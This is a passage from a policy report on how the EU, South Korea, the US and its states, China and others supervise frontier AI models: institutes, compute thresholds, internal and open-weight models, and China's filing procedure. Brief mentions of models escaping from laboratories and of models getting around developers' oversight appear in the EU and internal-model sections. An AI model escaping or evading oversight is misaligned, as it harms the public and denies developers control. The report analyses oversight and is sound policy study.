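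The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts had already doubted in October that the Act covers such research. If the exemption protects the American developers, Europe will have much the same gap as China in supervising models that the public cannot use. OpenAI may have the weaker defence, because Stan identifies one of the escaped models as Sol, the company's flagship product, which is hard to describe as pure research.

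The case will also test the Office's independence. The Office has no board of its own and is part of the Commission, which also conducts the EU's trade relations. The Associated Press noted that recent European fines on American technology companies had irked President Trump. A commissioner weighing a fine against OpenAI will be aware of what it could cost European exporters, a concern that an agency independent of the Commission would have found easier to ignore.

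### South Korea's ministry and its safety institute

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its full title names two aims, the development of AI and the "establishment of trust", and the Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for both. The ministry funds and promotes the country's AI industry and also supervises companies under the Act.

When officials there suspect a breach, they can demand documents, inspect the company's premises and order it to stop or correct what it is doing. Large foreign developers without an office in the country must appoint a Korean representative to receive such orders. The penalties are light, and the government promised companies at least a year without fines, so for now the ministry relies mainly on guidance.

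The Act also provides a legal basis for the Korean AI Safety Institute, which the government opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, with a planned staff of about 30. Its researchers study risks, develop ways of evaluating models and work with institutes abroad, but they can't give companies orders. In Brussels, the office that evaluates a model may later fine its developer. Korea's separation of testing from enforcement may encourage companies to be more candid with the testers, but the ministry then has to rely on another organisation's specialists when it wants to challenge a developer.

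### Institutes that test by agreement

An AI safety institute without legal powers needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Developers have reason to give it, because government testers know things about weapons and hacking that companies are not allowed to know, and companies may hope that cooperating will make binding rules seem less urgent. Voluntary access also allowed the institutes to start work years before any law required it. But a developer can limit or end that access, and an institute that depends on goodwill has some reason to soften its public criticism.

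| Institute | Parent body | Start | Resources made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 | £100 million at the start; £66 million a year by 2025 |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Department of Commerce | Announced November 2023 | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | About 30 staff in 2025 |
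| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | S$50 million for the centre as a whole |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Announced January 2025 | No separate figure |

The British institute is the largest. It grew out of a government taskforce set up in 2023, and it has recruited researchers from the leading AI companies by paying more than the civil service usually does. Its director, Adam Beaumont, says in a panel discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) that the institute tests models before and after release, gives research grants and publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. He wants many independent evaluators to develop around such tools, similar to auditors in accounting.

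The institute's work depends on agreements with the main developers. Google DeepMind, for instance, signed a wider research partnership with it in December 2025. No British law on AI requires developers to give the institute access to their models. Other British regulators, such as the data protection authority and Ofcom, which enforces online safety law, can compel companies to act within their own fields, but neither is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous.

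Even the EU relied on this kind of goodwill until August 2026. Before then, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed members of the European Parliament. Virkkunen told them that from August, companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, access. Companies face no such obligation in Britain or the United States.

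### The American centre

The United States set up its AI safety institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department measurement laboratory with a reputation for staying out of politics. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name and giving more weight to national security and American competitiveness.

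It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which carried an Associated Press investigation from November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a version of the same story, describes a tiny division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research.

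The end of publication is probably the most damaging of these changes. An institute that cannot block a release or fine anyone still has some influence if it can publish its findings, because customers, journalists and foreign governments will read them. Closer ties to the White House are harder to judge. They could give a small technical team more influence with the companies, since few developers want to antagonize a president, but they also make it easier for an adviser with other priorities to suppress an unfavorable test result without outsiders knowing.

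The White House also announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised its own voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests concern models' hacking capabilities. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

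Keeping parts of such a document secret is reasonable, since a detailed test of hacking ability could also guide hackers, but secrecy about the whole scheme is harder to defend. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a set of proposals from the Federation of American Scientists for strengthening Executive Order 14409, argues that Americans should not have to accept consequential AI outputs on "institutional faith". Outsiders must take an unpublished test largely on faith, because they cannot tell whether it is demanding or a formality.

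### Japan, Singapore and India

Japan's institute belongs to a public agency for information technology and serves about ten ministries and agencies. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 added a strategy headquarters above these bodies, under the prime minister. It lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but the Act contains no fines. Japanese firms tend to take official guidance seriously, so the approach may work better there than elsewhere. An American developer with few staff in Tokyo is less certain to respond the same way.

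Singapore made an existing university research centre its AI safety institute. In the panel that Digital Watch recorded, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, compared the country's interest in AI safety to its interest in aviation. Singapore builds no aircraft, she said, but it runs a major airport, so it has to care how others build and maintain them. She wants AI safety turned into standards and, where needed, law, but warned that badly aimed rules could give citizens "a false promise" of protection. The binding law she cited requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified. It applies to the platforms that spread the images but not to the developers of the models.

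India's institute is a network of universities and research centres that work on questions such as bias, deepfakes and testing in Indian languages. A hub in the ministry's IndiaAI Mission coordinates them. In guidelines from November 2025, the government gave the institute an advisory and research role and saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage. India's large market could give it considerable leverage over foreign developers, but the government has so far used little of that leverage to address frontier risks.

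### The American states

The federal government tests AI models by agreement with their developers, while three states have passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, splits supervision between two existing authorities. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that prepares the state for earthquakes and wildfires, and the public can report them there too. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law.

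One of California's provisions addresses the oversight gap found in both China and the EU. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the state learns something about systems the public has never seen. But the developers write these summaries themselves, and the office's emergency planners may not have the expertise to notice what is missing.

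New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Developers report to that office, and the attorney general can sue. The state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The department is used to examining unwilling companies and has enforced cybersecurity rules on banks since 2017. This may be a better background for supervising AI than disaster relief, although knowing how banks fail is little help in assessing a model that can write malware.

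Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as the New York law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The three states' laws can matter beyond their borders. A developer that writes a safety document for California has in practice written it for everyone, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

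The Trump administration wants one national AI policy in place of state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. The White House then asked Congress to override such laws. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so the executive order left existing ones in place. In November 2026, California's law was still in force and New York was preparing to enforce its own.

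The midterm elections that month made Congress less likely to override the states' AI rules, especially with a bill that put nothing in their place. Democrats won both chambers, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. But some Democrats would also prefer a single federal law, so Congress could still override the states.

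### International bodies and declarations

The institutes have an international network, founded in San Francisco in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, another title without "safety". The members, which do not include China, run joint tests and compare methods.

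The United Nations has a scientific panel with a much wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 experts assess evidence and do not supervise anyone. The United States voted against their appointment. Xinhua reports that in a brief on 22 November 2026, the panel advised that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, by using existing systems or adapting open-weight ones. For most UN members, how to do this is a more pressing question than how to inspect the laboratories that build frontier models.

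The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke in Barbados at an AI safety summit that the UN and the Barbadian government organised. He said countries differ enormously in their ability to respond to AI risks, and called for a multilateral framework for managing them, backed by credible and independent oversight. He wanted countries to agree on it within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN has rarely moved that quickly on a technology, and Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so a successor will have to take up the proposal.

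Smaller groups can agree faster, usually by promising less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing warnings could still be useful, because an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in one country can attack a company in another within hours.

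Several governments want a permanent international body for AI. Finland and Norway lead an initiative for one that would monitor AI safety; 20 other countries have signed it and the EU supports it, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. American opposition is the main obstacle to both. Virkkunen acknowledged in the autumn that the United States rejects international regulation because it fears harm to innovation, and Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". Without the United States, a monitoring body would have no authority over most of the leading developers, though it could collect and compare its members' incident reports.

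In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in the city. Chinese officials describe it mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI and help developing countries build capacity, with common rules as a further aim. That may attract governments that see little benefit to themselves in debating frontier risks. The proposal doesn't include letting foreigners inspect Chinese models.

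Direct talks between the United States and China would matter more for frontier risks than any of these bodies, because their companies build most of the leading models. Officials from both governments held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment covers only their own armed forces and gives neither government any right to check what the other's companies are training.

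## Which models fall under supervision

Legislators use five main criteria to decide which models and companies a supervisor can act on: training compute, the developer's revenue, the number of users, the use or sector, and influence on public opinion. Most laws combine two or more, and a model can be far above one threshold and far below another.

### Five ways to draw the line

A compute threshold is based on the expectation that dangerous new abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If that is right, officials can monitor a few large developers without supervising thousands of smaller models.

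A revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue doesn't measure how capable a company's models are. A start-up with billions in investment and nothing yet on sale could train a model as powerful as OpenAI's and still count as small.

The CAC's December 2025 draft rules on chatbots that imitate human companions would have required a security assessment once a provider reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. User numbers are a good guide to harms that grow with the audience, such as those from leaked conversations or bad medical advice, but a poor guide to weapons risks, where one user may be enough.

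Rules based on use apply to AI in sensitive fields. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education and law enforcement, and South Korea's "high-impact" category includes nuclear power, drinking water and loan decisions. Officials can apply these rules without measuring a model's abilities. The rules are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because it has no single use and its developer may not know what customers do with it.

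China's main test is influence on public opinion. Article 17 of the 2023 interim measures requires a security assessment and a filing for any generative AI service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from 2018 rules on online platforms, which cover forums, blogs, chat groups, short video and live streaming, as well as any other service that lets the public express opinions or can move people to a particular action. Officials apply the test broadly to chatbots open to the public, with no minimum size. A history chatbot with 500 users can fall under it, while a protein-design model sold only to drug makers probably does not, although a biosecurity specialist would worry more about the protein model.

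### The thresholds in the laws

| Rule | Training compute, in operations | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: models "with systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption | The Commission can designate other models with equivalent abilities or impact |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Extra duties if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
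| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a broad and serious risk to life, safety or basic rights |
| China, 2023 interim measures | None | The provider offers the service to the public in mainland China |
| China, draft export catalogue of October 2026 | At least 10²⁶ | Alternatively, at least 2 trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten |

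In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Developers of these models have basic duties, such as documentation. Heavier duties on systemic risk begin above 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act that include number of parameters, benchmark results and reach. It presumes wide reach once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

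California defines frontier models by compute. Any developer of such a model must publish a report when releasing it and notify the state of critical incidents. Developers with revenue above a set threshold must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different test. It combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost above $100 million, and also covered cheaper models distilled from a frontier model, meaning smaller models trained on the larger one's outputs. Later amendments replaced the cost test with one based on revenue and brought the law close to California's.

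A model must meet all three of South Korea's conditions, so few can qualify. When the law took effect in January 2026, officials said no model then in service met all three.

California and the EU also count training computation differently, so the same model can have a different total under each law. California counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The recitals of the EU's AI Act add the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

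### Frontier models below the compute line

A frontier model can fall below the 10²⁶-operation threshold, because its abilities depend on more than training compute. Its developer may have more efficient methods than its competitors, or may let the model compute for longer before it answers. For example, a company with one model above the threshold could release a second, equally capable one that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

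The second model would fall under the EU's definition, because its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but not under California's, New York's or South Korea's. A model below the EU threshold would be covered only if the European Commission designated it, perhaps after an alert from its Scientific Panel.

California's SB 53 would still cover the company, because it defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, at least one frontier model. But the law ties nearly every duty to the developer's frontier models. If the company's revenue was above $500 million, it would have to keep a published safety framework for its first model. It could still release the second without the report that SB 53 requires for frontier models, and it would not have to report an accident with that model.

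In practice this may change little at a company like Anthropic, which already publishes safety reports on its main releases. It would matter more with a developer that trained every model efficiently and published nothing, because that company could build models as capable as the leading ones without California requiring a report.

Supervisors trying to find undeclared frontier models from the outside would have to estimate training compute from what developers have made public. If those estimates are unreliable, a compute threshold depends on what developers declare. Campaigners complained to EU leaders about this weakness in November.

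### The effect of efficiency gains

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues put a number on this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), where they placed models and benchmarks on one common scale in order to compare systems from different years. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If an ability costs C₀ operations today, its cost after t years is then

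C(t) = C₀ / 6ᵗ

If the number of operations required for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that requires 10²⁶ operations today would require about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. It would fall below the American and South Korean thresholds within the first year and below the EU's after about 15 months.

The sixfold yearly gain is an average over many benchmarks, and the compute needed for a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, may fall faster or more slowly. But the conclusion holds even if the estimate is off by a fair amount. The compute needed for the same ability would fall below 10²⁵ operations in about 25 months with a threefold yearly gain, and in 12 months with a tenfold gain.

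Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are meant to catch each new ability when it first appears, in the largest models of the day. By the time a model trained with less compute can do the same, supervisors have studied the danger, and hospitals, banks and software companies have had time to prepare. Efficiency gains alone do not refute this argument. A frontier model trained below the threshold would be a bigger problem, because supervisors would miss it while its abilities were still new.

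Lowering the threshold would catch such models, along with many harmless ones, and it would have to be lowered repeatedly. The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed thresholds of their own in Announcement No. 48, which would add 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November, according to the text Xinhua published.

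The catalogue bans the export of prohibited technologies outright and makes exports of restricted ones subject to official review, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre. The new prohibitions would cover technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, models trained on China's "core data", and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

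The restricted list sets thresholds for frontier models. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the magazine 南风窗, a model's core technology is restricted if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or its abilities rank in the global top ten. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive legal category than core data, are restricted whatever their size.

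A model can meet a parameter threshold but fall below a compute threshold. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N in the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D counts only the active parameters. Training a model that has 2 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations on 30 trillion tokens. That model would meet the Chinese parameter test but stay below even the EU's compute threshold.

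The ranking test adjusts as the technology improves, unlike the fixed thresholds. 南风窗 gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and so falls below the parameter threshold, but ranks among the world's ten best models. But rankings differ, and a developer could move in or out of the top ten because of a competitor's release.

The draft restricts agents based on their measured abilities. An agent technology is restricted if, for instance, it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the subtasks. Another test is whether it can choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools 90% of the time. These tests reflect a supervisor's concerns more directly than compute does, but the score depends on which tasks the tester picks.

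The ministries began collecting information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take ownership or control of it. The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters must state who will receive the technology, what it will be used for and the expected price, and they must judge for themselves whether it is on the list. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

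The commerce ministry said in a statement carried by CCTV News (央视新闻) that it wanted to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. It cited the risks of attacks on critical infrastructure and of "non-state actors" obtaining such tools, and said the proposed revision did not target any country. The Associated Press report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) placed the proposal in the context of the technology race with the United States.

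Commercial control seems to be at least as important a motive. 南风窗 links the policy to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025. That December, Manus agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026. A company in the same position today would have to register before a foreign buyer took control, so officials would know about the deal in advance.

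### Models used only inside the company

The rules on internal models matter most if developers keep their strongest systems to themselves, perhaps to speed up their own research. California addresses this most directly, because SB 53 covers a model once its developer has trained it, whether or not anyone outside can use it. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the state in writing. New York's amended law largely follows SB 53. Neither law expressly empowers officials to stop internal use. Both cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a powerful internal model could fall outside them if its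 developer trained it efficiently.

In the EU, most duties begin when a developer places a model on the market. Recital 97 of the AI Act excludes a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, provided that it does not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that writes most of a company's software is "essential" to its products. The Commission has a stronger case once the developer releases the model, because Article 55 covers systemic risks from the model's development as well as its use. The Commission may have no case if the model never leaves the company.

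South Korea's law applies to businesses that provide AI or offer products and services that use it, so it probably doesn't cover a model that its developer uses only internally. In Britain, Japan, Singapore and India, and at the federal level in the United States, AI officials depend on the developer's cooperation to oversee any model, whether internal or released.

Chinese police and ethics committees can address some of the dangers of internal models, as described earlier, but no body has the express task of assessing those dangers. Under the draft export controls, an unreleased model can be subject to registration if its developer licenses it abroad or sells the company to a foreign buyer. A developer that keeps the model in China for its own engineers does not have to tell the commerce ministry about it.

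### Open-weight models after download

Regulators can best supervise an open-weight model before its release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. California's legislators faced this problem with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but only the copies they still controlled.

The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. Developers of open-source models that do pose systemic risk must assess and reduce it, just as developers of closed ones must. The Commission can order a withdrawal, which would stop downloads from the developer's page but do little about existing copies. Some responsibility can pass to whoever modifies the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original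 training compute becomes the provider of the new version. Few companies will come near that threshold because fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of that compute, yet even a small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

California and New York require frontier developers to report, not others who download the weights. In China and South Korea, a company that builds a public service on a downloaded model has duties as a service provider, so officials can hold it responsible. These rules don't cover a person who runs the model privately, though ordinary criminal law still applies to what they do with it.

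The Chinese draft largely leaves open-source releases unrestricted. Its controls exclude technology already in the public domain, and new open-source releases qualify for automatic licences, a process the ministry, quoted by Xinhua, describes as basically "report and export". Of the models above 2 trillion parameters that 南风窗 names, the open versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max would therefore face no real restriction, while Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 would. This approach makes sense for protecting trade secrets, since published weights are no longer secret, but less sense for preventing misuse, because a hacker can use published weights just as well as stolen ones.

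The first registrations suggest light supervision. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. It also argues that open weights spread the ability to supervise, because testing a model costs far less than training one and any government or research group can do it. This argument is correct but incomplete. The American centre tested DeepSeek's downloaded models in 2025, and British testers could do the same without anyone's permission, but if they find a dangerous ability, they can only warn people about it and cannot withdraw the model.

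### Foreign models reached over the internet

A model on a server abroad is easier to control than downloaded weights, because it still has an operator and regulators can cut the connection. China relies on cutting the connection. Under Article 20 of the interim measures, the CAC can have the relevant bodies take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not offer their services in mainland China. People who get around the block use models that no Chinese supervisor has assessed.

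The AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Most foreign developers of general-purpose models need a representative in the EU, and the Commission can fine developers or restrict their models. These powers work well against American companies with European offices and customers, but a developer with neither could ignore a fine for some time.

Data protection authorities have moved faster than AI supervisors in such cases. In January 2025, Italy's authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company said that European law did not apply to its service. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea's privacy commission got DeepSeek to pause new downloads in February, and they resumed in April. Neither authority assessed whether the model was dangerous, and neither could stop people from running DeepSeek's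 weights on their own machines.

South Korea's AI Basic Act now applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users. A foreign company without a Korean office needs a local representative if its annual revenue exceeds 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), its AI services earn more than 10 billion won, or a million people in Korea use its services on an average day. Foreign companies below all three thresholds are still subject to the Act but don't have to appoint anyone in Korea to receive orders.

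California and New York do not limit their laws to American developers, but state lawyers would have trouble enforcing a judgment against a company with no assets there. The federal Commerce Department, however, can prohibit technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, as it did in 2024 with the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and it could treat a Chinese chatbot the same way. Britain would have to rely on its privacy and online safety regulators, and Japan would have to rely on the foreign company's cooperation.

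Under China's draft export controls, other governments would still have to supervise Chinese models used in their countries. The controls cover restricted models that a company installs on a customer's servers abroad, with automatic licences available if the company uses its own overseas cloud. They don't cover access through a website, an app or a programming interface. Officials had discussed broader limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to a July report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under the October draft, a bank in Frankfurt could keep using a Chinese model on a server in China without an export licence, and any check on that model's safety for European users would be up to European supervisors.

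## Filing and notification before release

Before a model reaches the public, a government can require its developer to obtain a licence, complete a filing, notify an authority or publish a safety document. Only a licence and China's version of filing let an authority keep a model off the market, although people often use "approval" or "registration" for all four.

| Duty | Example | What the company does | Can the authority refuse? |
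|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | China's network access licence for phones with a built-in AI agent | Submits the device for testing and waits for a permit | Yes |
| Filing | China's procedure for generative AI services open to the public | Submits documents and test accounts and waits for a number | In practice yes, by withholding the number |
| Notification | The EU duty for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Informs the European Commission within two weeks | No, though it can restrict the model later |
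| Publication | California's SB 53 | Publishes a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | No |

### A licence in the strict sense

China's industry ministry, MIIT, issues network access licences for telecoms equipment, and a manufacturer can't legally sell a phone in the country without one. On 6 November 2026 the ministry added checks for phones, tablets and wearables with a preinstalled AI agent. According to National Business Daily, the manufacturer must show in testing that the agent works properly with the device, and must undergo a fraud risk assessment. If the device later changes substantially, the manufacturer must report this to the ministry and submit the device for testing as required.

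The notice also covers software updates. Before sending users an upgraded agent over the internet, a manufacturer must write an upgrade plan, have experts assess it and consult on it, Xinhua reported. This is sensible because an update can quickly give an agent new abilities without any change to the phone.

### China's filing, step by step

The duty to file comes from Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), but in practice there are two filings. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains the difference, drawing on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The algorithm filing dates from 2022 and was designed for recommendation systems. Companies can file up to ten working days after launch, and the process is largely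 a formality. The CAC later added a much harder procedure for generative AI, which takes place before launch.

A product may need both kinds of filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, give the example of a product that combines generative AI with search and ranking algorithms. The company makes an algorithm filing for the search and ranking and a generative AI filing for the rest.

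The city government's guide for companies in Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the generative AI filing in roughly these steps:

1. The company contacts the CAC's provincial office and obtains a filing form.
2. Its staff assess the model and write a safety assessment report. They also prepare the user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
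3. The company submits these documents to the provincial office, along with test accounts for the model.
4. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If they find faults, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
5. The provincial office forwards a successful application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical evaluation. If the application fails at this stage, the company has to start over.
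6. The CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list. The provider must then display the model's name and number prominently in its product.

The company has to supply test accounts both with and without its additional content filters. Many chatbots have such a filter, a separate program that blocks certain questions or answers. Officials can compare the two kinds of account to find out whether the model itself gives acceptable answers or the filter merely hides the bad ones. This matters if other companies will later build products on the model without the same filter.

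Bit Wise's sources disagreed about who does the testing. Some said provincial offices ran their own tests, others said those offices only passed documents to Beijing, and some lawyers said the CAC had given the work to outside agencies. The Guangzhou guide indicates that provincial officials are supposed to do the testing in Guangdong, but practice may differ elsewhere.

The 2018 rules on online platforms determine when a provider has to reassess its service after launch. The triggers include a new function that could influence opinion, a new technology that changes the service substantially, a large increase in users and the spread of illegal content that existing safeguards failed to stop. The CAC or the police can also order an assessment. None of these triggers depends on a measured ability of the model, such as skill at hacking. If an updated model became much better at finding software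 flaws, its developer would have to judge whether the change was substantial enough to require a new assessment.

### Whether filing amounts to a licence

The Chinese word for filing, *beian*, means putting something on record, and it is legally different from a permit. Article 23 of the interim measures deals separately with services that need an administrative permit under other laws, and the Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create permits through departmental rules such as the interim measures.

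Scholars have disagreed about how filing works in practice. As Bit Wise recounts, Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, while Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The paper's interviews mostly support Sheehan. Lawyers described companies retraining their models repeatedly until the CAC was satisfied. One said a company could not really fail because it could always adjust its model and try again, though some might have to keep doing so for a long time.

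The Guangzhou guide also supports Sheehan, since it tells companies what to do if officials reject an application. So does a statement of 6 December 2026 from the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau, reported by National Business Daily, that calls filing a *zhunru* (market admission) procedure. The bureau doesn't decide how the CAC's procedure works, but its wording suggests that other parts of the government also see filing as a condition of entering the market.

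Filing is therefore close to licensing, but it lacks the protections that licence applicants have. An agency that refuses a licence must normally decide within a fixed period, give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. A company on its fourth round of corrections to a chatbot may have no formal refusal to appeal against. The CAC also publishes successful filings but not failed ones, which limits what the public can learn.

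Companies have confused filing and licensing from the start. In July 2023, shortly before the interim measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The store told developers that they lacked the licences required to operate in China, according to the law firm Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). App stores still help to enforce the rules. According to Yin and colleagues, stores have to verify an app's compliance before listing it, and the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content.

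### Registration for applications

A company that builds a public service on someone else's filed model usually goes through registration (*dengji*), a lighter procedure. The local CAC office handles it without sending the application to Beijing for a second review, and issues an "online number" instead of a filing number.

The authorities differ on how much checking registration involves. Under the Guangzhou guide, a company applying for registration does not have to submit a safety assessment report. The police bureau said in December that each company using a filed base model must still complete its own registration and safety assessment. The two positions may be compatible if a company must carry out the assessment but need not submit it. Still, the police could later ask a small developer who followed the guide for an assessment that the local CAC office never requested.

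The police have a good reason for insisting on a separate assessment. Suppose a hospital connects a filed chatbot to its patient records. Even if the CAC tested the chatbot thoroughly, it could not have tested whether the chatbot would reveal those records, because the model did not yet have access to them.

### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, the CAC added 133 filings and local offices added 224 registrations. The 133 filings included three services that run on phones and one companion service. Registrations grew by about 31% in those two months and filings by 12%, so a growing share of the services the public uses is entering through registration, the lighter procedure.

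Beijing had 259 filings and 195 registrations by mid-October, about a fifth of each total, according to a Science and Technology Daily article carried by Xinhua. The city's share of use is probably larger, because its leading models have more than 2 billion registered users combined.

The same CAC notice lists a change to the details of only one filed service during the two months. Developers update their models far more often than that. Some may file a new version as a new service, and small updates may not affect the filed details, but one recorded change among 1,245 listed services makes it doubtful that the filings describe the models now in use.

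### Companion services

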